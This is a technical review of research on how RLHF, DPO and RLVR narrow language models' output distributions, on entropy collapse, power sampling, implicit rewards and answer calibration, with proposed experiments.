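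The RLHF models consistently predicted text worse than their base models. This is expected on web pages, which RLHF doesn't train a model to continue, but they were also worse on instructions and conversations, the kind of text they had learned to produce. Li and colleagues also used the Shannon game, in which a model guesses what comes next until it is right, so only the order of its guesses matters. The RLHF models ranked likely text poorly, which overconfidence alone can't explain. Adjusting the temperature can't fix this because it doesn't change the ranking.

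The RLHF models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on text they had written themselves. The average for base models was well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text. On human text, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did, so their extreme confidence appears mainly in text they have started themselves.

Li and colleagues examined how this confidence affects whole responses by drawing 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that the base and RLHF models used a similar variety of short phrases. Even so, the most common 10-gram (a run of ten consecutive tokens or words) appeared in an average of 60 of the RLHF models' 100 responses. They then lined up the responses with software that biologists use to align genetic sequences, and found "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters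 that recur at the same place in at least a fifth of the responses. These passages appear in the same order, like the headings of an outline, and most of the variation is in the text between them. The base model's responses had no such structure.

A probability near 1 inside an anchor span shows that the model is producing the wording it usually uses in that answer. The probability would be just as high if the passage were false.

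### Must a model that acts be predictable to itself?

Li and colleagues argue that this narrowing is useful because an agent can plan only if it can foresee the effects of its actions, which for a language model include its own later text. A base model preserves the uncertainty of human writing, so one odd token can derail a long answer, and the risk grows with length. A model that keeps returning to familiar passages avoids this. On this account, a model needs low uncertainty about its own future text to act well, but it must keep the true uncertainty about other people's text to predict well. They conclude that a network of fixed capacity must make some trade-off between the two.

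The argument explains why a model's own text should be predictable, but not why the model should predict other people's text badly. One network could do both if the context indicated which task to perform. The RLHF models' lower confidence on human text shows that context already affects their predictions. The experiments don't show how much the two tasks compete for capacity, because they compare finished models without varying capacity on its own.

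To test whether the lost ability was only hidden, Li and colleagues trained both the base models and the RLHF models further on text like that in the test sets. The RLHF models still predicted worse, even on conversations. This shows that the ability is not trivial to recover, and they claim no more than that. Because the base models also received the extra training, the remaining gap doesn't show whether the RLHF models returned to their base models' original level.

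Li and colleagues also trained a linear function on the hidden states of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to predict up to three tokens beyond the next one. The base model's states predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's states predicted the base model's text. This suggests that the RLHF model kept only part of the base model's information, but a linear function reading one layer can miss information that the network stores in another form.

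These experiments cover models with up to 70 billion parameters that predate the spread of RLVR, and Li and colleagues call for tests on more models and more training runs. The RLVR studies discussed below measure how varied a model's own outputs are and its success over repeated tries, not how well it predicts human documents. We therefore can't assume that the finding about prediction extends to reasoning models.

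### The model that RLHF did not train

People can easily misattribute narrow outputs, as happened with the 2022 forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, an instruction-following version. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same evasive reply every time, often with token probabilities above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

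Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference to the reply about bugs. At 1.9, the text became nonsense before the model gave a different answer. When the author changed words in the middle of a reply, the model often returned to the same ending. The author concluded that the change in the model was more complicated than a lower temperature, and attributed it to RLHF.

The author has since added a correction to the top of the post, after several credible sources said that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI apparently used supervised learning with log loss to train it to imitate samples that people had rated highly. A model trained this way can become narrow simply by predicting a narrow selection of text well. The post also cites narrow outputs from a model that did go through RLHF, a summarizer that repeated one template, including its misspellings. RLHF may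 therefore still cause narrowing, but the correction shows that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for it.

In the post, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution of random numbers than davinci did when the prompt imitated a session with a Python interpreter. Training had not removed the model's ability to spread probability evenly, though the model did not do so when the prompt used a question-and-answer format.

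### Entropy collapse in reasoning training

Researchers studying RLVR usually track the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the model's own responses. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. Entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in eleven models trained without a KL penalty. After a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a smaller drop in a search agent's training, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

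The usual explanation concerns which tokens gain. For a small change $\Delta z_a$ in each logit, the entropy $H$ of a softmax changes by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a q_a\,(\log q_a + H)\,\Delta z_a$$

The term in brackets is positive for options that are more likely than average (on a logarithmic scale) and negative for the rest. So entropy falls when training raises the probability of likely options or lowers that of unlikely ones. In the running example, $H$ is 0.90 and only A counts as likely. The first update raises A and lowers B and C, so all three changes reduce entropy. If B were always the right answer instead, the first update would increase entropy. A steady fall in entropy suggests that the reward mostly goes to options that were already likely.

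The evidence for this theory is mixed. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between measured changes in entropy and the covariance between log probability and reward that the theory relies on. The paper suggests this is because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used in practice. Xu and colleagues, citing earlier work, consider a similar approximation accurate enough for diagnosis. In their runs, the updates that lowered entropy outweighed those that raised it, and reweighting the two groups kept entropy more stable.

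Clipping also affects how entropy changes during training. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of samples, and clipping makes it ignore further changes once a token's probability has moved too far, typically by 20%. Xu and colleagues found that the tokens held back by the upper limit tend to be ones whose growth would raise entropy, so a higher limit slows entropy collapse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports that a stricter lower limit can prevent the collapse. Entropy fell in much the same way when Xu and colleagues made only one update per batch, which leaves nothing to clip, so clipping is not the whole cause. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite problem, "entropy explosion", in which the policy becomes so random that noise swamps the learning signal.

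A model can still have many possible responses when its token entropy is near zero. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, the entropy of an even choice among about 22,000 responses. Those responses might all end in the same answer or in several different ones. The average also mixes tokens that determine the course of a solution with tokens that only format it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, therefore protected entropy mainly at positions where the most likely tokens had similar probabilities. Across five mathematics tests, the accuracy of the majority answer was 35.5% with GRPO and 41.6% with their method. The accuracy of single responses rose less, from 30.3% to 32.7%.

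### Strategy collapse

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* studies how training narrows the range of solution methods. It groups responses into one strategy if training updates raise and lower their probabilities together. On mathematics problems, these groups corresponded to methods that people would recognize. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and response length, GRPO and two related algorithms will probably move nearly all the probability on a question to one strategy. It also proves that good accuracy on questions with varied answers requires a minimum number of usable strategies.

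In the experiments, accuracy often improved for a long time and then dropped abruptly, even in runs with a KL penalty. The linearity argument describes a limit with the highest expected reward, so a run that ends in low accuracy has moved away from its objective and has not reached that limit. Narrowing need not lead to a drop on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The paper attributes this to each question having only four possible answers.

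Its remedy supplies four solution methods for each training question and penalizes unequal growth in their probabilities. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 56.7% on AIME26, a mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% for the best ordinary training method. With 128 tries per problem, the lead was 32.6 percentage points. Some of the narrowing under ordinary RLVR is therefore avoidable, and avoiding it can improve accuracy.

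### Does RLVR only sharpen the base model?

If reward mostly favours what the base model already preferred, RLVR might add little to its abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. It compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RLVR versions on mathematics, and made similar comparisons on code and visual reasoning. The RLVR models solved more problems with one try, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version at $k = 128$.

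A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one try rises from 5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries falls from 99.9% to 50%.

The base models' success seems to come from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. The base model also assigned the RLVR model's responses about the same probability as its own likelier responses. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes existing reasoning easier to sample and does not create new reasoning. By contrast,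 a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every $k$.

This conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Softmax gives every response some probability, so a response can only count as "already in the base model" if it can be found with a practical number of samples. Yue and colleagues accept this, and note that 128 to 1,024 samples were enough. But the comparison of response probabilities used only two problems, with 16 responses from each model. Even if the RLVR model fails a problem 128 times, it may still give a correct solution a small probability. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether a model trained for much longer or at a much larger scale would overtake the base model.

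In one side experiment, they raised the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. It still solved fewer problems than the base model over many tries, so a single temperature does not undo the narrowing. In another, they added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which left single-try accuracy about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, so the penalty did not preserve the base model's range.

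### Sharpening without a reward

If RLVR only sharpens the base model's distribution, sharpening it without any reward should give the same gains. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled from a base model's power distribution, in which a response's probability is proportional to its original probability raised to a power $\alpha$. The power applies to whole responses, whereas a low temperature applies to each token separately. Suppose a first token X has a probability of 0.4 and leads to one certain continuation, while Y has 0.6 and leads to six equally likely ones. With $\alpha = 2$, X has a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and Y a total weight of $6 \times 0.1^2 = 0.06$, so the model chooses X 73% of the time. Squaring only the first token's probabilities would reduce this to 31%.

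With this method, base models did about as well on single answers as models trained with a leading RL algorithm, and sometimes better. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which made the sampling more than ten times faster, argues that such results strongly support the view that reasoning abilities credited to reinforcement learning are largely latent in the base model. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) built the sharpening into the network by training a model to imitate the power distribution. With a single response, the trained model scored 11.6 points higher than the original model, compared with the 12.4 points gained by choosing among sixteen of the original model's responses.

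*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that when reinforcement learning uses the base model's own log probability as the reward, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ is a power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. This policy contains no information about correctness that the base model lacked.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether the power distribution is responsible for the gains. They fine-tuned a model to match it more faithfully than the usual samplers do, but the improvements were noisy and limited to certain models and sampling tasks. They suggest that the samplers work simply because they select responses to which the base model assigns very high probability. This explanation still supports the idea that useful reasoning is already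 probable in base models. But it weakens the claim that RLVR produces the same distribution as sharpening, because two methods can reach the same accuracy while assigning very different probabilities to wrong answers.

### Which stage does the narrowing

Finished models have usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and then RLVR, so a comparison with the base model mixes their effects. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the variety of responses after each stage in two lines of models, Think and Instruct. Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct lost most of its variety during DPO. RLVR used the same method in both lines, but it narrowed Instruct further and left Think room to explore. The paper attributes the difference to how much variety remained, since Think was already at its lowest level when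 RLVR began. It also suggests that the breadth of the supervised data may determine how much supervised fine-tuning narrows a model.

How much each training stage narrows the distribution varies. Supervised training on selected text was apparently enough to narrow text-davinci-002's outputs. RLVR is also enough by itself, because Yue and colleagues found narrowing in mathematics experiments on models that had gone straight from pretraining to RLVR. These findings concern the variety of outputs, which is different from how well a model predicts human text. Li and colleagues compared base models with finished ones, so their results do not show which stage damaged that prediction.

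### An experiment to separate lost from hidden

Ordinary retraining can't show whether a model's ability to predict text was lost or only hidden, because the new text may reteach what the model had forgotten. An experiment could avoid this by using word frequencies that are found in no other text. Developers would pretrain a model on a corpus with many invented names, where each occurrence of a name is followed by one of three invented words. The frequencies of the three words would differ by name, for example 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for one name and 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 for another. A control model would have the same pretraining without the sentences containing these names.

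Both models would then go through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR, and the developers would save a copy after each stage. For half of the names, RLVR would give a reward of 1 for the most frequent word and 0 for the others. This would push probability towards one word without revealing how frequent it was. The other names would not appear after pretraining, so the model's predictions for them would show any general damage. Another copy of the first model would get an equal amount of extra training on ordinary text with log loss, to measure how much it forgets without any reward.

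The developers would first look for the planted frequencies in the outputs, using several prompt formats and temperatures. They would then retrain each copy with log loss on documents that contain none of the invented names. If the original frequencies returned in the first model but not in the control, they must have survived in the network, because the model could not have learned them from the retraining.

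If the frequencies did not return, the last step would be to show both models the planted sentences again and count how many each needs to learn the frequencies. If the first model needed fewer than the control, some trace would have survived. If it needed as many, the frequencies would be lost for practical purposes, and the saved copies would show at which stage that happened.

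## Whether implicit rewards match real rewards

In theory, the log-ratios between the optimal policy under a KL penalty and its reference model can be used to calculate how much more reward one response earns than another. Trained models only approximate that policy, so researchers have compared the implicit rewards calculated from the models' log-ratios with human preferences and correct answers.

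### First tests on Reddit summaries

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they had trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant described an offer of 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers changed a correct summary of the post to say that the offer was 250k for a management position. Both errors stood out in the implicit rewards of single tokens, and the scores of the other tokens hardly changed. This qualitative example fits their claim that DPO can learn which tokens deserve credit, but it doesn't show how often errors can be found from the scores.

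Rafailov and colleagues also searched for summaries with a high probability under the trained model. They used beam search, which keeps several unfinished responses, extends each and retains the most probable. With five beams, the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. The researchers interpret this as over-optimization, in which a search finds text that the learned reward scores too highly.

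The improvement at five beams is weak evidence about the log-ratio. A response's log probability under the best policy depends on both its reward and its log probability under the reference model, so more probable summaries might be better because of either one.

### Why preferred answers can become less likely

During DPO, the probability of the preferred responses often falls. The loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair, so it can decrease even when both responses become less likely. The table gives an invented example with $\beta = 0.1$.

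| Response | Reference probability | After DPO | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.23 |
| Never compared | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

The preferred response now has the higher implicit reward of the pair, by 0.21, but it is less likely than before.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall in implicit rewards to the common practice of first training the reference model on the preferred responses. When they did this, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell, while the gap between them grew. Without this step, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero.

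The average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses is below zero after any change to the policy, good or bad, so falling likelihoods alone don't show that DPO has failed. But they mean that probability is moving to responses outside the data, which Rafailov and colleagues warn could cause overfitting. The response with the highest implicit reward in the table is one that nobody has judged.

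### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers normally need a label for every step to train one. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided step labels by using implicit rewards. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, marking only whether the final answer was right. They then scored each step as $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its tokens.

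For the test, three models wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, and the scorer chose the solution whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. The table gives the average accuracy over the nine combinations of model and number of solutions. The last column shows how often the scorer was right when it solved the problems itself.

| Scorer | Accuracy of chosen solutions | Accuracy as a solver |
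|---|---|---|
| None (one solution per problem) | 39.1% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probabilities only | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.8% | – |
| Implicit reward, log loss on right or wrong | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| Implicit reward, DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |

Math-Shepherd is an earlier method that labels each step by sampling many ways to finish the solution. It needed about 39 times as much computation as the version of implicit rewards with log loss, and implicit rewards performed slightly better.

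However, more than half of the gain over a single solution came from the original model's probabilities, without any reward training. Yuan and colleagues also dropped the reference model from the DPO score without losing accuracy. The test therefore supports using a trained model's probabilities to choose between solutions, but gives little reason to prefer the log-ratio.

The last column shows a more serious problem. Every policy is the best one for its own implicit reward, so if the DPO model's implicit reward had ranked every correct solution above every incorrect one, the model's sampled solutions would have been correct at least as often as the original model's. Instead, accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. The implicit reward probably overrates some incorrect solutions that the DPO model now produces but the three solution-writing models rarely do.

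The size of a step's score also needs care. Yuan and colleagues prove that the implicit reward accumulated up to step $t$ is

$$q_t = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big]$$

where $r$ is the implicit reward of the finished response. They call this an expectation of the reward, but it lies between the average and the maximum, and a small $\beta$ brings it close to the maximum. Suppose right solutions get 1 and wrong ones 0, apart from a constant. With $\beta = 0.05$, as in their experiments, an unfinished solution that the reference model completes correctly half of the time gets 0.97. One that it completes correctly 1% of the time still gets 0.77. A high score therefore mainly indicates that a right ending is possible.

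The scores from the version with log loss can rank ordinary solutions, but they can't be calibrated probabilities for solutions that are likely to be right. Training applies a logistic function to the implicit reward and fits the result to the labels as a probability of being right, so a probability of 0.9 requires an implicit reward of 2.2. With $\beta = 0.05$, the trained model would have to make that solution more than $10^{19}$ times as likely as the reference model does. Since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, such solutions can together make up less than one in $10^{19}$ of the reference model's output.

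### Rewards from ordinary logits

On the RM-Bench benchmark, the reward that Li and colleagues extracted from logits matched the best purpose-trained reward model on average, but results differed widely between subjects. Guessing would score 50%.

| Subject | Reward from logits | Best trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7% | 69.5% |
| Safety | 91.2% | 95.7% |
| Mathematics | 56.7% | 60.6% |
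| Code | 53.2% | 54.5% |

On mathematics and code, where a checker could verify which response is right, neither reward was much better than guessing. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training, so the strong results on chat and safety don't show that a base model contains such a reward.

The extracted reward also depends on the prompt. When the model was instructed to judge as an academic, its judgments matched 76.9% of the academic preferences in another test set, but with instructions for literature and art, they matched 32.0% of them. This is useful for someone who wants an adjustable judge, but it means the logits don't contain one fixed reward.

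Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the reward derived from that same model. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. They describe these results as initial. The improvement doesn't show that the reward tracks correctness, because sharpening a base model's distribution can raise accuracy without any information about which answers are right. Part of the gain may also come from cleaner output, since in the example they print, the model drifted into nonsense and Python code before this training.

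*LC-ERD* (2026) uses the same proof to extract a reward from logits. The proof shows that the reward explains the model's training text, but experiments are still needed to test whether the reward is higher for correct answers.

### Comparisons with explicit reward models

An explicit reward model uses the same kind of network but adds a layer that turns its hidden state into a score. In 2024, Lin, Seto and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same preferences, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*). On new pairs from the training source, the two kinds were about equally accurate, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average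 and by 7% at most.

This difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

An implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them, so the added difficulty of writing probably doesn't explain why implicit reward models can be less accurate than explicit ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter implicit reward model could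 not write a single valid route, but it told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model.

A log-ratio can carry information about correctness that someone who only samples from the model would never see. Suppose the reference model writes a valid route once in $10^{12}$ attempts. With $\beta = 0.1$, giving valid routes an implicit reward 0.3 higher than invalid ones makes them at most $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as before, so they are still far too rare to appear in samples.

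Razin and colleagues attribute the weaker generalization of implicit rewards to their dependence on the particular tokens in a response. An explicit reward is computed from the response's hidden state, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. With an implicit reward, raising the probability of "Yes" at some position can lower the probability of "Certainly" there, despite their similar meanings. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed hidden states, they prove that an implicit reward model ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance.

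For longer responses, implicit reward models can do worse than chance. When four small models were trained to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree, both kinds of reward model were perfect on the original responses. On paraphrases with the same meanings, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit models were right only 2% of the time, so they nearly always preferred disagreement. The best policy would give equally rewarded wordings the same log-ratio, so the trained models were far from that policy on wordings they had not seen.

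The experiment was designed to expose this weakness and used only four responses of each kind, far less variety than ordinary preference data has. But Razin and colleagues also tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters and found implicit rewards less accurate than explicit ones when they paraphrased or translated the responses in a standard chat dataset. When they changed the subject from chat to mathematics or code, implicit rewards did as well as explicit ones or better. This is hard to reconcile with a result from Lin and colleagues, who found implicit rewards worse even when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles. They got that result with a single 2-billion-parameter model, so the evidence on changes of subject is unsettled.

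### Ranking by likelihood

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how often preference-trained models give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the leading models at the time did so less than 60% of the time on common preference datasets. The paper also calculated how well each model would do if training had fully optimized its objective, and found a large gap between that and the model's actual performance.

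This result concerns raw probabilities, so it is weaker evidence against implicit rewards than it seems. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, and DPO reduces this to 10 times. The preferred response now has the higher log-ratio, by 4.6, even though it is still less probable. DPO's loss depends only on the difference in log-ratios, so once that difference is large enough, further training changes the model little. The paper concludes that DPO is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

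Even the best policy can give the worse of two responses a higher probability. If people choose the better response 70% of the time, the standard model of preferences gives it a reward 0.85 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies its odds against the other response by about 4,800. The reference model can easily favor the worse response by more than that if the responses are long, since an average difference of 0.1 in log probability per token amounts to a factor of about 22,000 over 100 tokens. Knowing which response a model finds more likely therefore reveals little about its implicit reward without subtracting the reference model's log probabilities.

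### A test with a known reward

The log-ratio is a reasonable way to rank responses to the same prompt when they resemble the responses used in training. It is risky on new wordings, and riskier still when a search or further training selects for the responses it scores highest. None of these experiments supports treating the size of a log-ratio as a measured amount of reward, because nearly all of them tested only which of two or more responses ranked highest.

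The experiments on log-ratios used DPO or similar losses, which fit the log-ratio to labels directly. They show how well a network can learn a reward in this form, but not whether the reward used in policy-gradient training can be recovered from the model's probabilities. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) starts from an RLHF-trained model and tries to reconstruct its reward. However, it trains a separate scoring layer on the model's outputs with a loss that penalizes higher scores for toxic text, which builds part of the expected answer into the method.

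A decisive test would use a reward that the developers set themselves. They could invent many questions and have a program reward three answers to each with fixed chances, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They would choose these chances independently of how likely the reference model is to give each answer. They would then train copies of the model by policy gradient with several values of $\beta$, and save each copy at several points during training.

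If the general claim is right, $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratio should approach 0.3 between the first two answers and 0.2 between the last two, for every $\beta$, and stay there as training continues. If the order is right but the gaps depend on $\beta$ or keep changing, the log-ratio only ranks answers. Testing paraphrased answers and new questions that follow the same reward rule would show whether the result extends beyond the training samples. An explicit reward model trained on the same rewarded samples would serve as a baseline. A run without a penalty would show whether even the ranking holds in the RLVR set-ups that turn the penalty off.

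## What answer probabilities track after reasoning training

Much of the evidence that a trained model's probabilities still reflect its confidence comes from models that answer immediately, often with a single letter. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, and its answer share and answer-token probability can differ widely. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether each still tracks correctness.

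### Grouping answers by meaning

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of a model's responses that gave each answer to an open-ended question. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those that gave the same answer, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. For most mathematics responses, software extracted the final answer and compared the strings. For factual questions, another language model extracted a short answer and judged which answers were equivalent.

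The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model is right if that group has the correct answer. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where its largest group holds 70% of the samples. This tests only the top answer, so in the running example, a model that gave A 60% and B and C 20% each would count as calibrated, although B is right 30% of the time and C 10%.

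Small samples make the top answer's share look too high, because chance helps decide which answer is most common. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common one's share averages 0.62 in samples of 10 and 0.56 in samples of 50.

### Why log loss should calibrate whole answers

Pretraining scores one token at a time, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it can still calibrate a model's confidence in the meaning of a whole response. Their reason is that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple change.

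Suppose that on some set of questions a base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string that gives the top answer by 6/7, and that of every other string by 4/3, lowers the top answer's probability to 0.6. The log loss rises by 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the top answer is right and falls by 0.288 on the other 40%, so the average loss falls by 0.023 per question. A model is provably calibrated in this sense exactly when no change of this kind lowers its loss. The theorem holds for any way of grouping responses, including groupings unrelated to meaning.

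The change applies to whole responses, but a language model has to carry it out token by token. For a text $s$ and a possible next token $v$, let $g(s,v)$ be the probability that the response will end in the top answer if the model writes $v$. The new token probabilities are

$$p'(v\mid s) \;\propto\; p(v\mid s)\,\big[1+(w-1)\,g(s,v)\big]$$

where $w$ is the weight of strings with the top answer relative to all others, here (6/7)/(4/3), or about 0.64. If the first token is "Paris" and Paris is the top answer, $g$ is 1 and the token loses a seventh of its probability. If it is "Rome", $g$ is 0 and the token gains a third. "It's" leaves the answer open, so $g$ stays at 0.7 and its probability does not change.

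A model can therefore make the change easily if it can predict how its own answers will be distributed, even if it can't identify the right answer. It can plausibly do this for "What is the capital of France?", but it usually can't predict its answer to a mathematics problem before working through it, which is also why it is allowed to reason first.

The argument for calibration depends on log loss. If an answer is right 60% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has a higher expected log loss than one that gives it 0.6, but also a higher expected reward when training rewards correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, though their theory doesn't rule it out.

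The only step in this argument with a full proof is the equivalence between calibration and the absence of a helpful change. The argument also assumes, plausibly, that pretraining finds every change a network could easily learn. The result about tokens shows that a small addition to the network could represent the change, but not that training will find it. The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining text, so it does not guarantee calibration on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, for example.

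### Which models pass the test

The experiments covered base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after a chain of thought. This gave more than 650 combinations.

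Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, in either style and at every size. No other combination was reliably calibrated. The table gives Qwen3-8B's calibration errors on the competition-level problems, measured with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Response style | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| Full sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
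| Chain of thought | 0.203 | 0.126 |

The versions with 4 and 14 billion parameters had similar errors. An error of 0.947 means that the post-trained model nearly always repeated one answer and was nearly always wrong. The way Nakkiran and colleagues processed the replies may explain part of this error. Qwen models often reasoned even when the prompt asked for a short answer, so the researchers discarded replies to short-answer mathematics prompts if the first line was longer than 15 characters. The remaining replies may not be typical of the model.

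People normally use such a model on mathematics with a chain of thought, and in that setting the post-trained model had a lower error than the base model. Base models that reasoned were underconfident on both sets of problems, while post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder set.

Underconfidence here comes from comparing the share of reasoning chains that reach the most common answer with the accuracy of that answer. Suppose that on every question 60% of a model's chains end in the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones. The most common answer is then right almost every time, but its share is only 0.6. That share is the correct probability that the next sample will be right, but it is far too low as confidence in the majority answer. Rewarding correct answers raises the share. On easy problems this can bring it closer to the accuracy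 of the majority answer, but on hard problems, where the majority is often wrong, it produces overconfidence. This would explain the pattern in the post-trained models, although the experiments did not follow any model through training.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether calibration is related to how well a model can predict its final answer before working it out. On GSM8K, they gave five Qwen2.5 base models a small amount of extra training, for each of the three response styles, to immediately write the final answer that the original model would have reached, right or wrong. The original models were well calibrated in the cases where the trained models learned to predict these answers well. When the response included a chain of thought, the answers were hard to predict and the original models were poorly calibrated. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation across 15 cases,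 and difficulty or response length could affect both predictability and calibration.

The paper's evidence on reinforcement learning is less direct than its summary suggests, because the instruction-tuned models had gone through various mixtures of training. The closest to a controlled comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two, both trained with log loss, were better. This supports the claim that the training objective affects calibration, but the comparison covers only one line of models, and DPO on preferences differs from RLVR on checked answers.

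### The token written after the reasoning

The answer share is a sum over all the chains of reasoning a model might write, while the answer-token probability belongs to one chain. Suppose that ten chains are equally likely, that seven conclude A and three conclude B, and that the model then gives the answer it has just reached a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. The share of A is

$$\Pr(A) = 0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.696$$

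Almost every response gives its final answer token a probability of 0.99, although only about 70% of responses answer A. If A is right on 70% of such questions and B is right on the rest, the share of responses that answer A is almost perfectly calibrated. But a single response is right only 58% of the time, so the token's probability is too high by about 0.41. The model's uncertainty shows in which chain of thought it writes, and the token's probability leaves this out because it is computed after the chain is written.

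This can happen without any reinforcement learning. In ordinary text, the answer letter that follows "so it must be A" is nearly always A, so a probability of 0.99 for A is a good prediction of the text.

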